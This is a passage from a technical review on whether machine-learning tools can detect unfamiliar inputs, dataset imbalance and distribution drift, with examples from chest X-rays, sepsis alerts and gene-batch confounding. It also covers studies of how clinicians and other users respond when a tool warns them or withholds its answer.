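- **Modelling how common each kind of input is.** If the training data have 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, all equally frequent within their species, and each species makes up half of the data, any particular dog looks 100 times rarer than any particular cat. Neither is foreign.

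Larger models and broader training help, but even with the largest model, the first oracle had an error of more than 5% on the hardest images, and practical methods did considerably worse. Medical tools often face this hard kind of problem. In *Ask a Techspert* (Conroy, 2022), a Google engineer points out that skin conditions differ from one another far more subtly than a car differs from a dog.

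### What theory allows

Mathematical work explains why nobody has found a detector that works everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study when an algorithm can learn to detect foreign data from known data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error as its training data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and foreign data within a given set of possibilities.

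Detecting foreign data is impossible in general if it overlaps with known data. If a scan of a small adult looks exactly like a scan of a teenager, no rule based on the image can pass one and flag the other. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn to detect foreign data only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But the theorem describes what happens as the training data grow without limit, and the number of possible images is enormous.

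Detection is difficult because any finite training set fits many different assumptions about what other inputs are normal. A training set of a thousand adult scans could belong to a tool meant only for adults, or to one meant for everyone if the sample happened to include no children. The developer can't tell from the data which is true. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a universal detector and should design different ones for different situations.

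Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove a conjecture from the earlier work. They show that detection may not be learnable even when known and foreign data don't overlap, and even under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case with no fixed upper limit. But detection becomes learnable under that definition if there is always a gap of at least some known size between known and foreign data. Their algorithm accepts an input only if no scenario compatible with the training data would make it foreign. With a known gap, the algorithm is a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts any input within the gap's width of a training example and flags the rest.

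Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of data don't overlap and one of them is spread smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do reasonably well on benchmarks because benchmark data have properties like these. A developer can't assume that a hospital's data will have them, or know how far apart the two kinds of data are without examples of both.

### Is the input unusual, or is the answer wrong?

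A doctor mainly wants to know whether to believe the answer, and an unusual scan may still get a correct one. The two questions divide X-rays into four groups:

| | The classifier is right | The classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear adult scan | An adult scan with a pneumonia too faint for the classifier |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A ten-year-old's scan that the classifier reads correctly | An infant's scan on which it mistakes the thymus for a lesion |

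An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the whole bottom row, while an ideal detector of failures would flag the right-hand column. Leaving enlarged hearts aside, the software that Shin and colleagues tested made mistakes on only about 3% of scans of children over two. A perfect detector of unfamiliar patients would have flagged all of those scans, including the roughly 97% that the software read correctly.

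In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a runtime check by the wrong predictions it discards. Their experiments show that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar data can create a false impression of safety and don't identify which check is best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based systems that help aircraft land, calls unfamiliarity "at best, a rough proxy" for error.

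Judging checks this way also lets researchers compare methods from separate fields. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) did so in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, using several image datasets that included blurred images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. They measured the error rate among the answers that remain after the software withholds the least trustworthy ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. If the software withholds 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, then 5 of the remaining 80 are wrong, or about 6%. The team averaged this error rate over all possible thresholds for withholding answers, to measure silent failures directly. The simple maximum softmax probability did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced method consistently beat this simple one on medical images.

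The best method is still not very good. In the 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues trained two types of network on the NIH scans and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent errors on the NIH scans may be labelling mistakes. The best single warning sign was generally the margin, the distance between a finding's raw score and the threshold for reporting it. Given one correct and one wrong finding, the correct one had the larger margin about 61–69% of the time.

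In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's reported findings were wrong. Discarding the half with the smallest margins still left 42.1% of the rest wrong. For one network at Stanford, checking whether it gave the same answer on altered copies of a scan worked about as well as using the margin. Elsewhere, this check worked no better than the margin.

The study also tested whether saliency maps, heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, could help doctors spot errors by showing that a network had relied on the wrong area. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to the confidence-based check. This never improved error detection more than negligibly. For one network, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

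Confidence worked much better in a moderation tool. Conroy reports that Google's engineers trained Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity, to flag comments it scored with low confidence so that humans could review them. By reviewing those comments first, moderators could correct more than 80% of the tool's mistakes. That figure is hard to judge because the article doesn't give the share of comments they had to review, and moderators who reviewed everything could correct every mistake they noticed.

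Looking for unfamiliar inputs is still useful alongside failure detection. When an input belongs to a class that the model has never learned, every label it can give is wrong, so detecting the unfamiliar input also detects the failure. Confidence is a poor guide in this case, as Young and colleagues found with skin conditions missing from their training data. They also trained networks with an option to decline to answer, but these rejected the unknown conditions no more often than melanoma.

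According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, calls for runtime checks on a system's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation. The paper proposes discarding a prediction if that internal picture lacks the features on which the model normally relies. An image can look ordinary and produce a confident answer without activating those features. Checking for them comes closer to what a user needs than measuring visual similarity or confidence, but developers must first work out which features the model relies on.

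### Reporting every extrapolation

Some researchers think tools should tell users when an input is unfamiliar, whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong. In *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) propose that models report, with every decision, whether they have extrapolated and in which respects. They wanted the European Union to write this proposal, also known as "Clueless AI", into its AI Act.

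They define extrapolation using the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training data. With one feature, such as age, the hull is the range from the youngest to the oldest patient. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points on a chart. For an input x outside the hull, the software finds the closest point h in the hull, the one that minimises ‖h − x‖. The difference between h and x shows how far the model has extrapolated and on which features. A bank could learn that a loan applicant is much younger and better educated than any immigrant in the training data, and ask a loan officer to look at the case.

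In a standard dataset on income, about half of the test cases lay outside the hull. In a set of over a million patient records from the US veterans' health system, about 15% did. Some were only just outside, but Yousefzadeh and Cao judged that many were far enough away to matter.

For images, a yes-or-no report of whether an input falls inside the hull would be useless. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that above about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. The paper cites a theorem on points scattered evenly inside a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. As a rough guide, that means about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions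 and about 11 trillion for 100. A greyscale image of 500 by 500 pixels has 250,000 dimensions, so the tool would flag every chest X-ray.

Using a network's features instead of pixels doesn't solve the problem. When Balestriero and colleagues picked 10 of a trained network's 512 features at random, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull. With 30 features, the share was 0% to 14%, depending on the dataset. These networks correctly classify many images that fall outside the hull, so being outside it isn't by itself a sign of error.

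Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that many applications use only 10 to 50 features, and that the distance and direction of extrapolation matter more than whether it occurs. This is a reasonable defence for tabular data, such as loan applications. It also means somebody has to decide how far is too far, and they offer no general rule. When asked for evidence that extrapolation is harmful, they answer that the public may see a government's spending without first proving corruption. That comparison suits an auditor with time to investigate, but a doctor who sees the extrapolation notice on half of all patients will need to know which ones to worry about.

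The hull can also include inputs that are far from any training data. If a model's training patients were all aged 20 to 30 or 70 to 80, a patient of 50 is inside the age range, although the nearest training patient is 20 years younger or older. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed a network's internal activity into a few dimensions and found that most test inputs were inside the hull after all. So whether a model extrapolates depends on how one describes the data, and he too concludes that the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

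### Comparing each patient's image with the developer's images

In May 2026, Kev Coleman proposed Digital Similarity Analysis, a check for medical images, in Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Before a doctor runs an AI tool, separate software would compare the patient's image with the images the developer used to train and test the tool. If the image is an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the tool, seek a second confirmation of its answer, or give the answer less weight.

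The similarity score would combine four measurements:

- how similar the image is to the training images as a whole
- what percentage of the training images are very similar to it
- how similar it is to the test images as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest single test image.

The comparison would give more weight to similarity to the test images, because the developer has measured the tool's performance on them. It could run on the manufacturer's computers or in a private cloud, so hospitals would never see the training images. Coleman suggests building the comparison from existing methods, including ones that match shapes regardless of size and rotation, and offering it as a standard product that small hospitals could afford.

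He argues largely from the weaknesses of documentation. He doubts that doctors would consult a description of the training data for every patient, since they often neglect drug labels. Manufacturers also have reasons to disclose little, because the data are commercially valuable and critics might attack gaps in them. Even a complete description of patients' age, sex and race can mislead. A demographically diverse dataset may contain images that look much alike, and the same patient can look different on another machine or when another technician takes the image. A patient may therefore belong to a well-represented group and still have an image unlike any in the training data.

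These are good objections to relying on a demographic summary. They are weaker against a documented limitation based on test results, such as an error rate of one in four for infants, because those results show how the tool performed.

Coleman says that an outlier "does not predict a generalization failure" and that the thresholds still need empirical testing. Until someone sets and tests them, nobody knows how many bad answers the check would catch or how many good ones it would cast doubt on. Li and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the visual measurements will also be hard. Coleman avoids copying the tool's own features because that would expose trade secrets. This keeps the check from inheriting blind spots from the tool's training, but a general comparison may be very sensitive to a harmless change in contrast and barely sensitive to a small, unfamiliar lesion.

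The proposed check also doesn't account for whether the tool read the similar test images correctly. It would report a patient's image as familiar even if the image closely resembled ten test images that the tool misread. The developer already knows the correct answers for the test images, so the software could also report how often the tool was right on the most similar ones. That would bring the check closer to predicting errors, at least where there are enough similar images.

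Collecting fresh patient data makes outside certification expensive, and Coleman presents the method as a way to avoid it. But testing the thresholds would still require fresh patient data, with expert diagnoses to show when the tool was wrong. He suggests a pilot in the US veterans' health system, which has 1,380 facilities and over nine million patients. A useful trial there would run the AI tool on every image, including those the check flags, and compare its error rates on flagged and unflagged images.

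## Can a tool tell that a whole dataset is unbalanced or unrepresentative?

A check on single inputs can pass every record in a dataset that is unsuitable as a whole. Suppose the X-ray classifier correctly classifies 90% of ill adults and 90% of healthy ones, and its developer tests it on 500 of each. It gives 450 correct positive results and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of its positive results are correct. In the summer example, only 2% of scanned adults had pneumonia, and only 16% of positive results were correct, even though every scan looked ordinary.

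*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly ruled out sepsis in 87.6% of the others, but only 14.5% of its positive results were right. If 20% of the stays had involved sepsis and those first two rates had stayed the same, about 56% of its positive results would have been right.

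The mix of patients can change in the same hidden way. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, consider a hospital that mostly serves one subgroup of the patients in the developer's data. Each new image resembles some of the developer's images, so a detector of unusual images has nothing to find. The change can still do harm. Their own model for diabetic eye disease detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed a referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity. (The lowest figure comes from fewer than 300 images.)

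### Unrepresentative of what?

Software can tell that a survey of 950 men and 50 women is unbalanced by counting. Whether the survey is unrepresentative depends on the population the researcher wants to describe. If that population is a country's prisoners, 95% of whom are men, the survey matches their sex ratio, and a sample of 500 men and 500 women would not. To check representativeness, an analysis tool needs figures for the target population, such as census data, a hospital's patient records or percentages entered by the user. Without such figures, it can report the imbalance and ask what the data should represent, but it has no basis for calling the data unrepresentative.

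For a model already in use, the target is usually a reference set from the developer. Roschewitz and colleagues advise that this set represent the data the developer expects the model to receive. If the developer of the X-ray classifier used the test set in which half the patients were ill as its reference, the check would raise an alarm in any ordinary clinic right away. A biased reference set can also hide a problem. If it contains only men, the check will accept an all-male dataset as normal.

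### Counting groups and comparing their shares

The simplest check counts the records in each group and warns when a group is too small. The minimum depends on how precise the answer has to be. If 20% of each sex in the survey report a symptom, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for the 950 men and 11 points for the 50 women. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points, a developer needs roughly 140 cases in each group.

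Giving the women's answers more weight corrects the balance but does not add information. If the target population is half women, the weighted survey of 1,000 people is only about as precise as a balanced survey of 190. A good warning would include that number so the user can decide whether 190 people are enough.

To compare a dataset with a target, banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which they apply to credit scoring. For each group, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the shares, then adds up the results:

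PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose a hospital's patients become older:

| Age group | Old share | New share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln(0.4) = 0.137 |
| 40 to 64 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 65 and over | 25% | 50% | 0.25 × ln(2) = 0.173 |

The total is about 0.33. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a value between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates a small change and a higher value indicates a substantial one. Minitab's guidance for its commercial statistics package, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, puts the threshold for a substantial change at 0.2.

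These limits have little statistical basis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use them without reference to the rate of false alarms or missed changes. When two samples come from the same population, chance alone produces a PSI above zero, and the amount depends on the sample sizes and the number of groups. With 100 patients in each sample and ten age groups, the PSI would exceed 0.25 nearly one time in five even though nothing had changed. With 10,000 in each, a PSI of 0.01 would already be very unlikely to arise by chance. (Minitab's guidance states that the PSI tends to rise with sample size, but the part due to chance falls.)

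The index can also help assess datasets that nobody has fed to a model yet. In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues use it to examine whether a medical dataset reflects the wider population.

Developers can run such checks whenever new data arrive, using automated data validation. They set rules for each column, including its format, permitted range and the expected share of each category, and the software reports or blocks any batch of data that breaks them. This catches many ordinary faults, such as a hospital's switch to recording weight in pounds. But like rules for single inputs, checks on one column at a time can miss odd combinations. For example, a dataset could have the right share of women and the right average age even if all the women in it are over 70.

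### Testing images and other complex data

To compare new X-rays with reference data, a tool must first reduce each image to a few numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this, and using the probabilities that the classifier already produces worked best overall. A two-sample test then assesses whether the new and reference numbers plausibly come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of each set that falls below each point on the scale. If 60% of the reference scans have a pneumonia score below 0.2 but only 45% of the new scans do, the gap is 15 percentage points. The test takes the largest such gap and calculates how often chance would produce one at least as large.

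In a classifier-based test, the software trains a second model to tell reference images from new ones. If this model does no better than chance on images it was not trained on, the test has found no difference. If it does better, the software can show the user the images the second model most confidently identified as new. An expert can then label a few of them to find out whether the original model makes errors on them.

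Rabanser and colleagues tried these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs that they had altered in various ways. The best method detected 19% of the changes with 10 new images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. It was worse at detecting an imbalance. When the researchers removed some or all of the images of one class, it detected this 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

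Classifier-based tests worked best in Koch and colleagues' experiments on 130,486 retinal images. With 500 images to train the classifier and 500 to test it, the method always detected the simulated changes in image quality and in how many patients had other illnesses. A change in the proportion of men and women was far harder to detect, because a patient's sex isn't visible in a retinal image. The method needed 30,000 training images to detect that change 79% of the time. A clinic that takes 100 images a day would need about ten months to collect that many. If the clinic records each patient's sex, counting the men and women would reveal the change much sooner.

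### Estimating how common a disease has become

Counting doesn't work for prevalence shift, because nobody yet knows which new patients are ill. But software can estimate the number from the model's own alarms. If the model detects a share *s* of ill patients and wrongly flags a share *f* of healthy ones, then

estimated prevalence = (share of patients flagged − f) / (s − f).

If the X-ray classifier flags 260 of 1,000 scans, the estimate is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. If it flags 116, the estimate is 2%. The second estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points even with 1,000 scans, so this method can distinguish winter from summer but not 2% from 3%.

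The formula assumes that *s* and *f* have stayed the same. Suppose the true prevalence of pneumonia is still 2%, but a new scanner makes the classifier flag 20% of healthy chests instead of 10%. The classifier will now flag about 214 of 1,000 scans, and the formula will give an estimated prevalence of 14%. If the hospital adjusted the classifier for a pneumonia outbreak, it would make the classifier worse.

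Roschewitz and colleagues designed a method to separate these two causes. It estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference set to match, and compares the images again. If the difference disappears, the cause was prevalence shift; if it remains, the images themselves have changed. The researchers compared features from a network trained without diagnostic labels, because comparing the classifier's outputs detected under 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. In simulated prevalence shifts, the method identified the cause correctly 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000.

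This is useful because the remedies differ. If only the prevalence has changed, recalculating the probabilities is often enough. A change of scanner may require adjusting the images or retraining the model.

### Small samples and very large ones

A statistical test can miss a large imbalance in a small sample. If 7 of 20 patients are women and the target is 50%, a standard test would not flag the imbalance, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time. In a sample of a million patients, the same test would flag 50.2% women, because a departure at least that large would occur by chance only about 1 time in 16,000, even though the difference would be too small to matter in almost any analysis.

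A test by Rabanser and colleagues flagged a difference of this kind between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had long treated the split as random, but the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, though it did not harm the classifier.

A check should report the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance. When a dataset has few records, such as 20 patients, the check should also state how large an imbalance it could have missed, because "no problem found" would be misleading on its own.

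### Drift alarms in hospitals

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of these methods, applying them to 239,235 chest X-rays from a group of three hospitals in Ontario. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the resulting shift in the data after a delay, while the model's average AUROC barely changed.

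The same study found that detection depends heavily on the type of change and the number of images. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it. A 40% increase in men was detectable with 4,000 images but not with 500, and a small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

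The AUROC may have stayed flat because the change that triggered the alarm was harmless, or because the average hid a decline. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, scores for individual diseases changed more than the averages did. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, warns that stable totals can hide a change within vulnerable groups and recommends monitoring each group separately.

An alarm may reveal little about whether a change in the data is harmful. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two public classifiers on them. A test on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then changed the features in ways that mathematically cannot affect the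 outputs. The feature test raised an alarm every time, and the output test never did.

However, which test worked better depended on the kind of decline in performance. Changes in the average probability best predicted how much less accurate the stated probabilities would become, while a feature-based measure best predicted how much worse the classifiers would become at ranking ill patients above healthy ones. Both classifiers fell short of the study's minimum standard for accuracy, but with two better classifiers, the harmless changes also showed up in the features and not in the outputs.

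A drift alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to test the model on newly labelled cases, as Kore and colleagues suggest. Labelling is expensive, so it makes sense to do it when something appears to have changed.

A tool can sometimes tell by counting its own alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed Epic's sepsis model across four health systems as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

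Software could have noticed the change earlier. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It reached 10.6% one week after the week of the first case and 15% a week later. The number of alerts took a week longer than the share to leave its earlier range, because the hospitals were emptying. To catch such changes, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a figure over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Setting a narrower range gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

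Even so, the chart could not have shown whether the model was failing. More alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled elective operations and so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy.

### When all the cases come from one batch

Some analysis tools that take a whole dataset as input can, in one situation, detect with certainty that it cannot answer the user's question. Laboratories often measure gene activity in batches, and readings differ slightly between batches because of the chemicals or equipment. Suppose a laboratory measures 60 patients with a disease in one batch and 60 healthy people in another. A gene's average reading is 7 in the patients and 5 in the healthy group. The disease could account for the whole difference of 2, or the batch could, or the disease could add 5 while the batch subtracts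 3. The data fit all these explanations equally well, so no statistical method can distinguish between them.

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula that measures how close a study is to this situation. If batch *i* contains *aᵢ* cases and *bᵢ* controls, the effective sample size is

ν = Σ 1 / (1/aᵢ + 1/bᵢ).

A batch without any cases or without any controls adds nothing. For 60 cases and 60 controls in two batches:

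| Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cases, 30 controls | 30 cases, 30 controls | 30 |
| 50 cases, 10 controls | 10 cases, 50 controls | 16.7 |
| 60 cases, no controls | No cases, 60 controls | 0 |

Software can calculate this from the list of samples before it analyses any genes. A hard stop is defensible if the result is zero, because the check is simple arithmetic and cannot raise a false alarm if the list is correct. The software needs to block only the comparison of cases with controls. Its message could suggest a remedy, such as measuring some of the controls again alongside the cases.

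The intermediate designs are more misleading because the software still returns an answer. Many researchers first remove the estimated batch effect while preserving the difference between groups, then analyse the adjusted data as if there had never been any batches. In the second design above, that analysis assumes an effective sample size of 30 when it is really 16.7. Collecting more samples in the same proportions doesn't help, because both numbers grow together.

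Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. With the two-step method, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the drugs. Only 11 did when the researchers instead included the batch in the statistical model. The original study prepared its data differently, so 2,011 isn't its published result. In a less unbalanced experiment, the counts were 1,003 and 377. The two-step method produced too many apparently significant results even from random numbers.

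Two of the tools, limma and Partek, already came with warnings not to run their batch correction before this kind of analysis, but Nygaard and colleagues found such warnings often vague and suspected that users did not always heed them. The documentation of a third, ComBat, had recommended the risky procedure, and its developers later changed the documentation. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* describes the safer alternative, in which the software corrects for batches and compares the groups in a single model. DESeq2, a common package for gene data, stops with an error if the user includes both batch and group in the model and the two coincide exactly.

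All these safeguards require a record of the batches. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in COVID-19 models trained on images from several hospitals. If most of the infected patients came from one hospital, a model could learn to recognise that hospital's scanner or watermark instead of the disease. A tool can warn about this only if each image is labelled with its hospital.

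### Combining datasets with different mixes of cells

A hard stop is much less suitable when an imbalance may be real. Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells use integration software to combine datasets from different laboratories or methods. The software is meant to remove technical differences so that cells of the same type are grouped together. If a cell type occurs in only one dataset, the software may wrongly merge it with a similar type in the other. Sousa et al. (2025), in *Coralysis enables sensitive identification of imbalanced cell types and states*, warn that such errors lead to wrong labels and affect later analyses.

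*A comprehensive benchmarking study on computational tools for cross-omics label transfer* tested 27 methods that use labelled cells from one type of measurement to label cells from another. All of them performed poorly on datasets with very different mixes of cells. When the researchers removed the cell types that occurred in only one dataset, 18 of the methods improved on at least one measure of accuracy. In *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, two popular tools mixed diseased human skin cells about equally with healthy and diseased mouse cells, and a third matched the diseased human cells more closely with healthy mouse cells. These results could hide signs of the disease from a researcher looking for them.

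*Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data* found that when the mixes of cell types differed greatly, methods given some information about cell types preserved real biological differences better than methods given none.

Software can also check the result. Bioconductor's *Correction diagnostics*, part of the documentation for a large collection of biology software, suggests measuring how much each cluster's share of cells varies between batches. Large variation may mean that the software failed to match cells of the same type, or that one batch contains cells the other lacks. The numbers look the same in both cases, so the tool can flag the cluster, but someone who knows the tissue has to decide which explanation is right.

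## What do people do when a tool warns them or withholds its answer?

A check is useful only if people make better decisions when it warns them or withholds the tool's answer. Researchers have usually estimated this benefit by simulation. They collect decisions people made without AI and assume people would decide the same way when the tool withholds its answer. Experiments with real users show this assumption often fails.

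### When clinicians get no answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested selective prediction on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease). A patient can have more than one, and each is treated differently. The clinicians read case descriptions drawn from real patients and chose treatments. An AI tool scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100.

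Every clinician first treated three patients without the AI. The researchers then randomly divided the clinicians into two groups for six more cases. One group saw all the AI's scores, including the wrong ones. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score. The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Wrong score withheld |
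|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The researchers point out that missed treatments may do these patients more harm than unneeded ones.

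The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the remaining accuracy gap between 55% and 62% was not. The researchers compared each AI group only with the cases treated without AI, so they report no significance test for the improvement from 50% to 55%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the later decline.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing score for pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, or the scores still on the screen may have brought the other diseases to mind more easily. Clinicians missed these treatments even though everyone in this group had to confirm, before the cases began, that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

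The researchers chose which scores to withhold by using diagnoses they already had from a review of each patient's records by at least four physicians, rather than a real detector. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, most of them wrong, and deliberately made the selection slightly imperfect, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real check would leave many more wrong scores on display and hide more correct ones. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians react to nearly ideal withholding, and a hospital should expect less from a real check.

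Clinicians who had used decision support tools in their practice coped much better:

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Wrong score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, 78 clinicians with AI experience | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Correct decisions, 181 without | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, with AI experience | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Missed treatments, without | 30% | 43% | 43% |

This might mean that people learn to interpret a missing score correctly. But the comparison was exploratory, without significance tests. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians (rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants), and any of these differences could explain the result.

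### A warning beside the answer

A developer can also show the answer with a warning. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared this design with withholding the answer. The study asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. It used a real deferral rule, based on the AI's own confidence, to select which photographs to defer to a person. Each participant judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 in each of four formats.

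| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No message** | 58.4% correct | About 56% |
| **"AI model deferred"** | 61.9% correct | About 59% |

(The study reports averages from which the two figures on the right follow.)

People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. When they were also shown the prediction, they were about as accurate as with no information from the AI. The researchers suspect that telling people about the deferral made them concentrate harder because it implied that the photograph was difficult, but they did not measure this.

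Showing the prediction lowered people's accuracy overall because they and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, and seeing its prediction without a message raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, people's own accuracy was close to chance, and seeing its prediction lowered it by 8.7 points. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. If the two effects on accuracy stayed the same, showing the prediction would start to help once the AI was right more than about 63% of the time.

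The chest X-ray software from the earlier sections was right on most children's scans, so hiding its score on all of them could do more harm than good. The photographs were also unusually hard to judge, and guessing would score 50%. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

Withholding worked less well with the clinicians than with the Serengeti participants. Jabbour and colleagues think this may be because their software hid only some of a patient's scores, while the Serengeti participants saw either the whole prediction or none of it. When one of three scores is missing, a busy reader can easily mistake it for a negative result. Neither study tested this explanation, but it gives developers of tools with several outputs a reason to be careful about hiding only one.

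### Unfamiliar cases are hard for people too

Withholding an answer helps only if the person can do better alone. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) examined this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* with three prediction tasks. They trained one simple model on defendants aged 25 or older to predict who would break the terms of release before trial, then tested it on younger defendants as well. A second model, trained with a similar age limit, predicted reoffending within two years. A third, which predicted people's professions from online biographies, was trained on longer biographies and then tested on shorter ones.

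For each task, 1,296 online participants each judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. A sixth of them worked without the AI's help, and the table compares their accuracy with the model's.

| Task | Familiar: AI | Familiar: people | Unfamiliar: AI | Unfamiliar: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
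| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks. If the first model had withheld its answers on young defendants and these participants had decided instead, accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. Doing the same for short biographies would have lowered accuracy by eight points. Model accuracy had dropped on unfamiliar cases, but it was still about the same as the participants' accuracy or higher.

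The other participants received various kinds of help, such as highlights of the features that influenced the model. They did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but no group did significantly better than the model.

In the task on release terms, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the case was unfamiliar. Participants who never saw the predictions also gave answers that matched them less often in unfamiliar cases, so the difference is probably due at least partly to the cases themselves, rather than to people sensing that the model was unreliable on them. In the biography task, there was almost no such difference.

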